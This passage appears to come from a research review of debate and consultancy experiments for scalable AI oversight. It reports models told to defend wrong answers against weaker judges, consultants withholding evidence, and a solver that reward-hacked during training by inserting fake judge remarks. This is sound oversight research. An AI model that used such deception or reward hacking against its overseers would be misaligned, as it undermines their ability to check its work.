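On GPQA, 93.5% of the answers that Haiku accepted unchanged were right, compared with 51.1% of Sonnet's final answers in the other runs. For the two GPT models, the figures were 97.6% and 62.8%. For the two Gemini models, they were 97.3% and 90.7%, a gap that could be due to chance.

On Humanity's Last Exam, the answers that Haiku accepted unchanged were 7.1 percentage points *less* accurate than the rest, although this too could be chance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the judge may have lacked the knowledge to check the hard claims and challenged only those it partly understood. With GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answers accepted unchanged were 27.9 points more accurate than the rest. Both the judge and the model it questioned were different in this pair, so we can't tell from these data whether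 a better judge made the difference.

The theorems guarantee protection from deliberate deception, so Zhang and colleagues also gave Sonnet the right answers to the GPQA questions and told it to defend wrong ones. Haiku, which wasn't told about this, accepted 12 of the 198 wrong answers (6%). When they also told Sonnet that the judge was a smaller model and instructed it to keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted 18 (9%). The difference could easily be due to chance, and a strong model might find better strategies than these two.

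Haiku accepted 15% of Sonnet's honest mistakes on GPQA, a larger share than of its deliberate lies. But Sonnet made its honest mistakes on questions that were hard for it and probably for Haiku too, whereas Sonnet had to lie about all 198 questions, including the easy ones. The difference therefore doesn't mean that lies are easier to catch.

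## Experiments with human judges

The theorems take the judge's error rate as given. Experiments can measure it and show whether asking questions helps judges. In most of these experiments, human judges choose between two answers after reading or joining an exchange with debaters or a consultant who know more than the judges do.

### Early trials

In 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues ran small trials with physics questions to explore where debate fails. According to Michael and colleagues, the questions were simple but counterintuitive, and came mostly from the book *Thinking Physics*. The judges did not question the debaters, and the debaters had no verified evidence to show the judges.

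Later researchers mostly used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) asked people who knew a text to write one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. The arguments did not help the judges. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added a round of counter-arguments, and judges still did about as well without the arguments as with them.

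These judges had 90 seconds to skim the text themselves, and may have learned more from that than from the arguments. They could not ask questions, and the writers never had to defend a claim for more than one round.

### Questioning someone who has read the story

Michael and colleagues changed all of these conditions. Their judges saw only the passages of the story that the debaters or the consultant quoted. The stories were science fiction, about 27,700 characters long on average, and each round could include at most 500 characters of quotation. After each round, judges could write up to 750 characters of questions and comments, and they could continue for as many rounds as they thought worth the small penalty.

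The same 19 people served as debaters, consultants and judges. Twelve were on New York University's debate team, six were researchers on the project, and one was a master's student who had studied Jewish legal reasoning for six years. GPT-4 was also used as a debater and consultant, always with a human judge.

| Who argued | Debate: judge right | Consultancy: judge right |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84% of 154 | 74% of 96 |
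| GPT-4 | 78% of 87 | 80% of 76 |

When people argued, debate's ten-point advantage was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). Given the number of sessions, the true advantage could be anything from almost zero to about 21 points. With GPT-4 there was no detectable difference, apparently because GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges. Judges were right 87% of the time when it defended a wrong answer, but only 74% when it defended the right one. Human consultants defending a wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time.

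Seeing more of the story did not make up for the lack of an opponent. Judges in human consultancy saw 5.8% of the text on average and took four rounds, compared with 3.5% and 2.7 rounds in human debate. On average, they also scored worse than if they had given each answer 50% and stopped immediately. The scoring rule heavily penalizes confident mistakes, and many of these judges had become confident in the wrong answer.

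### What judges asked and how consultants hid the evidence

Michael and colleagues examined why the judge chose the wrong answer in each failed human session. In 13 of the 25 failed consultancies, the judge never got the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. In 11 of the 24 failed debates, the honest debater had not used the evidence well. In eight, the judge stopped after a single round or immediately after changing sides, so neither debater could answer the judge's last line of reasoning.

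The participants met regularly to compare notes, and their advice on questioning a consultant is the most detailed account from these experiments of what judges actually tried:

- Ask for a great deal of quotation, since nobody else will supply the evidence for the other side.
- Name the quotation to extend, by line number. Choose passages that look promising, or pick at random from parts of the story that the consultant has not touched.
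- Ask for evidence *against* the other answer, because a consultant who is asked for evidence in its favour can simply reply that the story contains none.
- Put the best case for the other answer to the consultant, who will then have to work harder to refute it and may slip.

Consultants learned to counter some of this. A dishonest consultant could deny that there was any evidence for the other answer, but a suspicious judge might wonder why that answer was an option. It was sometimes better to appear helpful and give the judge some evidence for it. The participants also warned judges not to believe consultants merely for engaging with the questions.

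This advice closely resembles the theory. Asking for an untouched passage at random takes the choice away from the consultant, just as drawing a number from 1 to 16 does for the permit. But the odds are much worse, because a block of 500 characters is under 2% of an average story. If one short passage settles the question, a random request will nearly always miss it. A denial that the story contains any contrary evidence is as hard to check as the claim that no document in the file extends the insurance. In at least one session, careful questioning brought out the right evidence, but Michael and colleagues did not compare tactics.

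### Debate with and without the judge's questions

The judges in this experiment could ask questions, had longer debates and could not skim the text, and any of these changes could explain the better result. In early pilots, Michael and colleagues tried debates in which the judge said nothing. The debaters repeated the same points, judges stayed confused about basic matters, and honest debaters often agreed to stop too early because they overestimated how convincing they had been. This suggests that questions help, but it is an impression from pilots.

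Khan and colleagues measured the effect of letting the judge interact with the debaters. Their debaters were two copies of GPT-4-Turbo that had read a story the judge had not. Each wrote 16 versions of every argument, and a third copy picked the one most likely to persuade. In static debate, the judge read three finished rounds. In interactive debate, the judge could also comment or ask questions after the first and second rounds.

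The researchers recruited 30 people through an annotation company and kept the 21 who agreed most with the others and explained their decisions best. The judges had a week of practice in which they saw the right answers, then a filtering round and one or two hours of training in giving realistic probabilities. In the main test, each judged 47 questions without learning whether they had been right, which produced 953 judgements across four protocols.

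Judges were right 88% of the time whether or not they could ask questions. Khan and colleagues found this surprising, because questions let a judge direct the debate towards whatever remains unclear.

The experiment could easily have missed a small benefit from the judges' questions. If the judgements were spread about evenly, each kind of debate received roughly 240, and the 95% interval for the difference in accuracy extends about six percentage points in either direction. An experiment of this size would have had only about a one in five chance of detecting a real increase from 88% to 91%, and about a four in five chance of detecting an increase to 95%. These figures are only a rough guide, because the same 21 people and 47 test questions recur throughout. There was also limited room for improvement. In the original QuALITY data, readers who had the whole text answered 89% of the hard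 questions correctly, although the questions in this test were probably somewhat clearer than those.

The judges' mistakes give a better idea of why the questions didn't help. In 67% of the debates that judges got wrong, the debater with the right answer had chosen its quotations badly. Often the story contained a decisive passage that the debater hadn't used. A judge could have asked for that passage, but only after suspecting that it existed. It was outside the judge's range of attention, to use Hintikka's term. Debaters ignoring a judge's question contributed to only 5% of the failures.

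### The same comparison for consultancy

Judges in Khan and colleagues' consultancies were right about 78% of the time. In a separate test with other questions, people who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time. The most common failure, in 74% of the cases that judges got wrong, was again that the judge could not extract the key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer. In another 14%, the judge accepted the answer of a consultant that had offered no plausible evidence. When a consultant showed no passage that contradicted its answer, judges could not tell whether it was honest and had none to show or was dishonest and withholding one.

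Consultancy also had a static version, in which GPT-4-Turbo questioned the consultant and the human judge read the transcript. Comparing the static and interactive versions therefore means comparing a model's questions with a person's. Khan and colleagues saw no significant difference between the two. Debate's lead over consultancy was clearer in the static version (p = 0.001) than in the interactive one (p = 0.048), which would fit a small benefit from human questions but could just as well be noise.

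When models did all the judging, they became more accurate as consultancy went on for more rounds, up to six. Khan and colleagues suggest that a model which keeps asking questions becomes less inclined to defer to the consultant. Extra rounds had no effect on accuracy in debate, and letting GPT-4-Turbo question the debaters made the model judges slightly less accurate. These results also hint that questions, if they help at all, are more likely to help when no opponent is present to raise the objection first.

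### Judges who already hold a view

A judge who knows nothing about a story has no strong opinion of it. In Michael and colleagues' sessions, 91% of judges began within five percentage points of 50%. People who judge claims about health or technology will often start with a belief that may be wrong.

Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on claims about COVID-19 and climate change. The judges were both people and AI models, divided into those with mainstream views and those with sceptical ones. Much of what follows comes from a later experiment on the same problem, by Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. That paper reports that human judges gained less from debate in the earlier experiment than in its own, but also started from higher accuracy. In the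 earlier experiment, AI judges given human-like personas did better than both people and AI judges without personas.

Many people have firm opinions about COVID-19 and the climate. Carro and colleagues wanted weaker beliefs and less familiar facts, so they wrote 100 pairs of statements on ten scientific and technological topics. In one pair, the United States either banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, restricting an existing market, or funded research on them and then concluded they were not viable. Someone who thinks nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft will tend to choose the second statement. No expert in these subjects checked the statements.

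The judges were online participants whose first language was English, and each took part in only one session. They first stated their general view of the topic, then chose one of two statements and gave their confidence. In the debate condition, they read three rounds of debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and could not ask questions. In consultancy, they questioned a single copy, which defended one of the two statements. In both conditions, they then chose again. The analysis covered 507 human decisions, including those from group conditions.

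| Condition | Judges | Right before | Right after | Mean confidence before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, read only | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58 → 68 |
| Consultancy, with questions | 80 | 51.25% | 48.75% | 57 → 73 |
| Debate, then a question on a related point | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 53 → 57 |

Only the rise in the first row is statistically significant (p = 0.028, after correction for the number of tests). The judges in that row began below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of the rise might have come from guessing again. But if they had guessed again at random, about seven people would have moved away from the right answer for every ten who moved to it. Instead, 19 moved to the right answer and four moved away. In consultancy, 16 moved to the right answer and 18 moved away.

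Debate probably helped more than consultancy, but the size of its advantage is very uncertain. The fact that one change was significant and the other was not is not enough to show that debate is better. Final accuracy was nine points higher with debate, but with so few judges the 95% interval runs from about six points in consultancy's favour to 24 in debate's. Comparing the changes in accuracy is fairer, since the groups started from different levels. On that measure, debate's advantage is about 19 points, with an interval from roughly 2 to 36.

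The consultancy result is more troubling for anyone who hopes to rely on questions. These judges had a real chance to question the model, but they became considerably more confident without becoming more accurate. They also had nothing to check its answers against, because the instructions forbade them to consult the internet, books or other AI systems, and the consultant had no story to quote from. The theory of unlimited liars predicts roughly this lack of improvement for judges in that position.

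Debate raised accuracy the most among people with wrong general beliefs, from 20% to 44%, compared with a rise from 62% to 70% among those with correct ones. Neither change is significant on its own, and the first group was still wrong more than half the time.

### Several judges instead of one

Carro and colleagues also put people who had read the same debate into groups of three and took each group's majority vote. The majority was right in 43% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting votes by confidence raised these figures to 46% and 65%, and 65% was the highest final accuracy for human judges in the experiment. Khan and colleagues had also found that pooling judgements helped, raising accuracy in debate from 88% to between 95% and 98%.

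Discussion was less useful. When judges discussed a debate in small groups, their accuracy stayed at about 63% while their mean confidence rose from 66 to 71. Questioning a consultant likewise raised judges' confidence without measurably improving their accuracy. When one person deliberated with two AI models, accuracy rose from 54% to 57%, but that may be chance.

### The same debates with model judges

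Carro and colleagues also gave the debates to AI judges, some with no assigned belief and some instructed to hold either the correct or the mistaken general belief. The table shows accuracy before and after the debate. Asterisks mark statistically significant changes.

| Judge | No belief assigned | Belief assigned |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% | 52.3% → 50.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% → 90.4%* | 51.5% → 52.5% |
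| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.8% | 53.8% → 60.9%* |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 50.3% → 60.1%* |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 52.5% → 53.8% |

Three small open-weight models did worse after the debate when they had no assigned belief, and one of them, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

Most of the larger models probably knew the facts already, so they had little to learn from a debate, and a persuasive falsehood could mislead them. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The results for judges with assigned beliefs are harder to interpret. Their instructions were to answer from the assigned point of view but to change their minds if the arguments were good enough, and a model that stayed wrong may simply have given more weight to the first instruction.

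Consultancy with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge shows how a questioner can defer to the answerer. Accuracy fell from 92% to 75% among copies that started with the correct belief and rose from 11% to 21% among those that started with the mistaken one. The consultant defended each statement equally often, so a judge that tended to agree with the consultant would produce this pattern. Debate instead moved the same model further towards whichever belief it had started with.

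Panels of model judges didn't help much either. Seven judges were no better than three. When three copies of Sonnet 4 had to reach agreement, the panel's accuracy fell from 49% to 44%, and the loss came from panels that had started with a correct majority. Discussion raised the accuracy of mixed panels of seven from 58% to 64%. The judges on those panels differed in both model and assigned persona, so either might explain the improvement.

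### What would test a way of asking questions

All of these experiments compare protocols, testing the effect of adding a second debater or of letting the judge speak. Judges who could speak asked whatever they liked. No experiment assigned one group of judges to choose passages at random, another to follow a search scenario, and a third to rely on their own suspicions. Khan and colleagues' result is therefore about the questions that 21 people happened to ask, at two points in each debate, and better questions might have had a larger effect.

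Carro and colleagues' design does not isolate the effect of asking questions. Their debate judges had two models but could not ask questions, while their consultancy judges had one model and could. The results would have looked much the same if questions had helped a little and the lack of an opposing model had hurt a lot.

The experiments also leave it unclear how much judges vary in their skill at questioning. In Michael and colleagues' human debates, the better half of the judges were right at least 90% of the time, and the top two made no mistakes in 36 debates. That could reflect careful reading as much as good questions. Khan and colleagues found that judges differed most when the consultant was defending the wrong answer, which is where one would expect a skilled questioner to stand out. But each judge saw only about 11 such cases, so luck must account for part of the spread. In the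 static half of those cases, GPT-4-Turbo had asked the questions instead of the judge.

These people are a fair test of the theories for some practical purposes. If a company hires people to supervise its models and gives them a text box and a week's practice, these results are a reasonable guide to how well those people will supervise. Michael and colleagues' judges were better prepared than that, since most were competitive debaters who discussed their failures together, and they still struggled with dishonest consultants.

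The experiments are a much weaker test of whether good questioning *can* work. In Hintikka's terms, the judges knew the rules of the game but had little or no training in strategy. None of the experiments taught judges to write out in advance what would have to be true for each answer to hold, or to prefer questions that would narrow the possibilities whatever the reply. The closest examples are the tactics that Michael and colleagues' participants worked out for themselves, but they developed these late, when most of the human debates were over.

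The judges also could not check the source directly, which most of the theory relies on. The judge of the permit application can open the file at any page. A judge in the story experiments could only ask for a passage, and a consultant could respond with a different one. Carro and colleagues' judges had no file. Teaching the judges erotetic logic might have made their questions tidier, but the answers would have been just as hard to trust.

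A fairer test would let the judge choose a few passages and see them word for word, whether or not the consultant wanted them shown. The researchers would randomly assign judges to different rules for choosing passages and allow everyone the same number of look-ups. In one group, an opposing debater would choose the passages. Each group would need about 1,000 judgements to give the test an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 78% to 83%. Khan and colleagues' main test had 953 judgements across all four of its protocols.

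## Experiments with model judges

Carro and colleagues analysed more than 75,000 decisions by AI models, about 150 times the number made by people. Model judges are cheap enough for researchers to vary the task, the protocol and the gap in ability between the judge and the strong model. They are also worth studying in their own right because developers already use models to grade other models' answers during training.

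### Hidden articles and visible problems

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues ran nine tasks of 128 questions each. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and the judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. In three tasks, only the strong model could read an article containing the answer, much as in the story experiments. In the other six, the judge saw the same material as the strong model.

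They compared static debate with consultancy, in which the judge model asked questions, and with *direct answering*, in which the judge had no help. They left out interactive debate because Khan and colleagues had found that the judge's questions made no difference. So only the consultancy judges could ask questions, as in Carro and colleagues' study.

When the article was hidden from the judges, they did better after a debate than after consultancy or alone, except for Gemma 7B, which did no better than it did alone. All of them did best when they could read the article. On the text tasks with nothing hidden, debate still beat consultancy but was barely better than answering alone. GPT-3.5 gained a little from debate (p = 0.037), Gemini 1.0 Pro's gain could be due to chance, and Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse with a debate than alone.

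The theorems about debate assume that the opponent raises the right point and that the judge can then settle it. Tasks with an article the judge can't see mostly test the first assumption, while tasks with nothing hidden test the second more. The second assumption held up much less well here. Gemini 1.5 Pro had little to gain from debate because the debaters were only as capable as it was, and Gemma 7B may have been too weak to follow the arguments.

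Kenton and colleagues also looked at cases where the strong model argued for the answer it chose itself. It chose correctly on 88% of the questions with a hidden article, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of those with images. In consultancy, judges found the model about equally convincing whether its choice was right or wrong. In debate, they caught many more of its mistakes but sided with it somewhat less often when it was right.

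### What rebuttal adds

A debate shows the judge the case for both answers and lets each debater reply to the other. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) separated these two benefits in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, using 433 questions about stories. The judge could not read the stories and asked no questions. It was a version of GPT-4 Turbo that they had fine-tuned on human verdicts, partly because the original model agreed with the consultant 72% of the time.

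| Arrangement | What the judge reads | Judge right |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | The case for one answer, which is right half the time | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | The case for each answer separately, with the two verdicts averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Both cases together, written independently | 75% |
| Debate | Both cases together, with replies | 77% |

Seven points of the nine-point gap in judge accuracy between single consultancy and debate appear without any rebuttal. The other two may not come from rebuttal either, because the debaters and consultants had trained for different tasks. Judges were also just as accurate after one-round debates, in which neither debater could reply, as after two-round debates.

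The theory relies on replies like the one in which debater B revealed that the insurer's letter was about another building. The debaters in this experiment were small models built on Llama 3 8B, and their replies rarely seem to have changed a verdict.

Training debaters to win raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points, whereas training consultants to persuade made no measurable difference. The trained debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as they had before training. The trained consultants mostly repeated themselves, and 98% of the quoted material in their second speeches had already appeared in their first.

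### One objection, then a verdict

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) tested how much of a debate the judge needs when nothing is hidden from it, using 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. A strong model wrote an answer, and the same model, acting as a critic, said whether it agreed and why. The judge then decided whether the answer was right. Unlike the debaters in earlier experiments, the critic did not have to oppose an answer it thought correct.

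The table uses *macro-F1* scores on a scale of 0 to 100. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies right answers and wrong ones, so a judge who accepts everything scores badly. The third column shows the judge's gain from the critic's first message, compared with seeing only the answer. The fourth shows the gain from a full debate, compared with a full consultancy. The last two show how the first message changed the share of wrong answers and the share of right answers that the judge accepted, in percentage points.

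| Task | Strong model and judge | Gain from first message | Gain from full debate | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | +18.5 | +14.0 | −35.0 | +1.8 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | +17.7 | +14.0 | −20.5 | +12.3 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | +14.0 | +15.7 | +8.5 | +33.3 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | −1.6 | +1.4 | +4.5 | +0.9 |
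| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | +2.3 | −0.2 | −0.6 | +3.4 |

Only the gains in the first three rows are statistically significant. In the first two rows, the critic mostly stopped the judge from accepting wrong answers. Opus 4.5, by contrast, rejected many right answers on its own because it couldn't solve the puzzles, so it gained most from hearing the critic agree that an answer was right.

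Exchanges after the first message added almost nothing. In the first three rows, the judge's verdict after the first message matched its verdict after the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. With Qwen3.5-35B as the judge, the score was 66.1 with the answer alone, 69.2 after consultancy, 84.6 after the critic's first message and 83.3 after the full debate.

A second consultant did not work as well as the critic. It raised the score by 2.1 points with one pair of Qwen models, which could be chance, and lowered it by 5.6 points with the other. A second consultant helped in Arnesen and colleagues' experiment, but there it always argued for the opposite answer. Here it worked out and defended its own answer, so the judge heard more advocacy but got no independent check of the first answer.

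Elasky and colleagues also tried letting the judge ask questions between rounds. In preliminary tests with Qwen3.5-122B, the questions had no significant effect on accuracy, and the researchers dropped them too. This leaves very little evidence about interactive debate with model judges.

### Judges who take the critic's word

In the three pairs that gained, the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the other two pairs, the critic was about as good as the judge, so the judge had little to learn from it.

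The judges in those two pairs also checked less for themselves once a critic had spoken. Elasky and colleagues reviewed transcripts in which the judge had reached the correct verdict. In these transcripts, gpt-oss-20B did its own checking in 67% of cases when it saw only the answer, but in 16% after the critic's first message, and it often summarised the critic's opinion as if it were testimony. The three judges that gained from debate did their own checking in at least 91% of cases when a critic was present.

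Five pairs are too few to show which of the two problems mattered more. The second would be especially troubling for the theory, because Zhang and colleagues' guarantee depends on how reliably the judge carries out checks. If an opponent's presence makes the judge stop checking, adding an opponent weakens the guarantee even though it is meant to help the judge.

Telling the judge to check harder can also backfire. The original instructions for the programming task told the judge to work through an example and be sceptical of the answer's defender. In a sample of debates where Qwen3.5-35B changed its verdict for the worse, it tended to invent counterexamples, often with arithmetic mistakes, and rejected answers that both the strong model and the critic considered correct. Simpler instructions raised its score after consultancy by 8.2 points and reduced debate's advantage from 14.0 points to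 7.3.

Model judges more often err by accepting wrong answers than by rejecting right ones. In *SLMJury* (2026), roughly 60% to 65% of the three best judges' mistakes came from accepting wrong answers. A judge of permits with this tendency would approve faulty applications more often than it rejected sound ones, though the proportion also depends on how many applications are faulty.

### How large a gap debate can bridge

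When Elasky and colleagues replaced Qwen3.5-35B with a judge as capable as the debaters, the judge's score when it saw only the answer rose from 66.1 to 80.1. Debate's advantage over consultancy shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3, because the new judge could already catch most of the mistakes the critic pointed out. So a judge needs to be weaker than the critic to benefit much, but strong enough to check what the critic says.

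Engels and colleagues (2025) studied the gap more systematically, according to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. They compared debate with three other oversight games, involving the party game Mafia, hidden flaws in code and war games. They measured the gap with Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. For the same gap, oversight succeeded most often in debate, but in all four games it succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

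Most of the theorems set no such limit, because they assume the debaters can always reduce the dispute to one small fact that the judge can check. In these experiments, the judge usually had to assess a whole argument in ordinary language, which gets harder as the argument gets more sophisticated. The decline that Engels and colleagues found is therefore consistent with the theorems, but it suggests that ordinary debates poorly approximate the protocols the theorems describe.

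### Strong models that settle the dispute themselves

If weak judges have trouble deciding between two strong models, the models could first try to resolve their disagreement themselves. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked two models to look for the *crux*, the premise or step that explains why they disagree. Each could then keep its answer or adopt the other's, for up to five turns. The judge read the whole exchange.

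They tested this on 620 expert-level questions on which exactly one of the two strong models had initially been right. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. Averaged over three sets of questions and two pairs of strong models, the results were:

| Method | Judge right |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Double consultancy | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |

On average, debate did no better than tossing a coin between the two models' initial answers, which would have been right 50% of the time. Double consultancy beat debate in eight of the 12 combinations of questions, strong models and judge. Replies seem to have confused the judges more than they helped here.

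The figure for disagreement resolution is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who always trusted the stronger model in each pair, Claude Sonnet 4 or Kimi K2 Thinking, would have been right 64.6% of the time without reading any discussion. The actual judge, GPT-4o-mini, also made few decisions of its own. The models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and the judge then accepted their answer 605 times out of 607.

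Accuracy therefore depended on which model changed its answer. GPT-4o changed its answer in about 86% of its moves, and the change was from right to wrong in 36%. When both models settled on the wrong answer, the judge had no disagreement to alert it to the error. Jiang and colleagues call this an "agreement trap".

Like the single-step challenge, looking for a crux reduces a large dispute to a small one. But the challenge works against a liar because the opponent gains by exposing the lie. Jiang and colleagues assume that both models are broadly honest, as Łupkowski and Urbański do for the sources in their questioning game. If both models want the permit approved, they can agree at once that all 16 conditions hold, even if some do not.

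### Checks that mislead the judge

Giving the judge something reliable to check ought to help, but a small test in 2026 found that a few checks can do more harm than none. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated questions about invented countries. The judge had not read the descriptions of these countries, but could ask a separate model that had read them whether the text supported a particular statement. The table shows how often the judge sided with the dishonest debater in 318 debates:

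| Judge | No questions | One | Two | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% |

With 20 questions, the larger judge made no mistakes, but only in a sample of 39 debates.

Some of the harm came from badly framed questions. In one debate, the judge asked whether a government body had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text reported the payment but mentioned no dispute, so the correct reply was that the text did not address the matter. The separate model answered "no", and the honest debater lost credit for a statement that was essentially true. Asking about the payment and the dispute separately would probably have avoided this. Failures of this kind account for about 60% of the cases where the larger judge went from a right verdict to a wrong one.

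The smaller judge more often asked about something irrelevant. It picked a true statement by the dishonest debater, learned that the text supported it, and concluded that the dishonest debater's case was stronger. This pattern accounts for about 80% of its reversals. The equivalent in the permit case would be confirming that the fire certificate is genuine and then believing debater A about the insurance.

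Of the experiments with model judges, this one comes closest to testing what logics of questions are for. Erotetic implication rules out questions whose answers leave every possible verdict open, and many of the smaller judge's questions seem to have been like this. The larger judge's failures concern a different assumption, that whoever answers the small questions answers them correctly. Nobody has repeated the test with a judge that must show how each question bears on the verdict before asking it.

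### Training against the judge

Only Arnesen and colleagues trained their debaters against the judge. The other experiments used models that were simply instructed to debate. Training matters because debate's guarantees apply to debaters who play as well as they can, and because developers hope to use debate to train models.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which one model's verdicts serve as another's reward. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which did not change during training. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

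Without a critic, the solver's accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while its reward kept rising. The solver had learned to insert remarks in which it posed as the judge or a critic. These appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. The solver was *reward hacking*, which means it had learned to exploit errors in how it was scored instead of doing the task better.

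In the debate version, the same model also learned to act as a critic, which was rewarded with the share of the judge's votes that the solver lost. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level for much longer. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%. The improvement of two percentage points is small, but the stability could matter more, because a developer without the correct answers can't tell when accuracy has started to fall.

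The critic exploited the judge too. In early runs with no length limit, it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate because the judge favoured long answers. Kenton and colleagues stabilised training by limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words, which left less room to explain subtle errors. They had also instructed the critic to confirm correct solutions, but late in training it rarely did, because it got no reward for conceding. Another group trained debaters on easier mathematics and found that solutions became more accurate while the critic fooled the judge with spurious objections. Debaters trained with a flawed judge can learn to exploit its flaws, and adding an opponent does not by itself prevent this.

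Rebuttal mattered more in training than in the earlier experiments, perhaps because the judge needs someone to answer a critic who bluffs but may need only the first message from an honest one. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by removing its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The critic then learned to bluff, often by inventing quotations from the solution. When the solver could reply, the judge focused on the mathematics again, and the solver's accuracy was nearly as high as with the stronger judge and no reply.

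The case for debate also assumes that a debater who has found a flaw can convince the judge of it. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained the critic with the answer key. The critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, but was slow to learn how to convince the judge of the correct verdict. The researchers suspect that the judge's verdicts responded too little to the critic's arguments, or were too inconsistent, for the critic to learn well from them.

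None of this directly tests the single-step challenge, because the judge had to decide whether the final answer was right. A solution with a faulty step can still end in the right answer, so even a judge who agreed with the critic about the step might have to solve the problem to judge the answer. Dividing the solution into short numbered steps did not help when there was no critic, as accuracy peaked lower than with ordinary solutions and then fell faster.

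### Mistakes that repeat

During training, the judge voted on each solution eight times, and the solver's reward was the average vote. But averaging doesn't help if the judge believes a fake remark attributed to "the judge" every time. The solver also learned to please the judge on new problems more easily than it learned to solve them. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the same trick may work on many questions, while each piece of mathematics is useful on only a few.

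According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) have shown in theory that systematic errors like these could let a dishonest debater win. Voudouris and colleagues suggest using juries of different judges, so that an argument that exploits one judge's weakness is less likely to fool the rest.

In Carro and colleagues' panels of AI models, the mix of judges affected whether those in the minority were more likely to give up right or wrong answers. In panels of seven copies of one model, they gave up right answers about twice as often as wrong ones (16.5% against 8.6%). In panels of different models with different personas, they gave up wrong answers more often than right ones (27.8% against 11.1%). Judges from different developers still sometimes make the same mistakes, and adding another judge prone to the same mistakes gives a dishonest debater one more vote.

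## Experiments on choosing and asking questions

In most experiments so far, judges who could ask questions asked whatever came to mind. A smaller group of studies varies the questions or measures their quality. Whether the results apply to oversight depends largely on who answered the questions, because a question that exposes an honest mistake may not expose a lie.

### One model examines another

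*LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023) used cross-examination to check factual claims. One language model made a claim, and another, the examiner, looked for contradictions by questioning it. The method assumes that a model that makes a false claim will probably say something else that conflicts with it.

The examination had three stages. The examiner read the claim and wrote questions, which the other model answered one at a time. After reading the answers, the examiner could ask follow-up questions for up to five turns. Finally, it declared the claim correct or incorrect. In one example, a model claimed that the Greek god of marriage is Hera. When the examiner asked who the Greek god of marriage is, the same model answered Hymenaeus, and the examiner rejected the claim.

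Cohen and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 questions from each of four datasets. ChatGPT examined each of its own claims three times, and the majority verdict decided whether the claim was rejected. This caught 76% to 84% of the false claims, and 82% to 87% of the rejected claims were false. Asking ChatGPT whether it was sure caught only 18% to 36% of the false claims.

It is less clear whether the follow-up questions helped. Cohen and colleagues report that GPT-3's F1 score on one dataset fell from 78.0 to 68.3 without them. (F1 combines the share of false claims caught with the share of rejections that were right.) But the 78.0 was for the majority verdict of three examinations. A single examination with follow-up questions scored 68.5, almost the same as without them, and on the other three datasets the difference was at most four points. Most of the apparent benefit of follow-up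 questions may therefore have come from repeating the examination.

The examiners asked six or seven questions on average. In a sample of 96 examinations, about 60% rephrased the original question, and about half repeated an earlier question in different words. ChatGPT broke the claim into logical sub-questions in about 75% of its examinations, compared with 10% for GPT-3. For example, to check a claim that Edmund is the second oldest of the Pevensie children in the Narnia books, it asked for their birth order, then their ages, then who came second.

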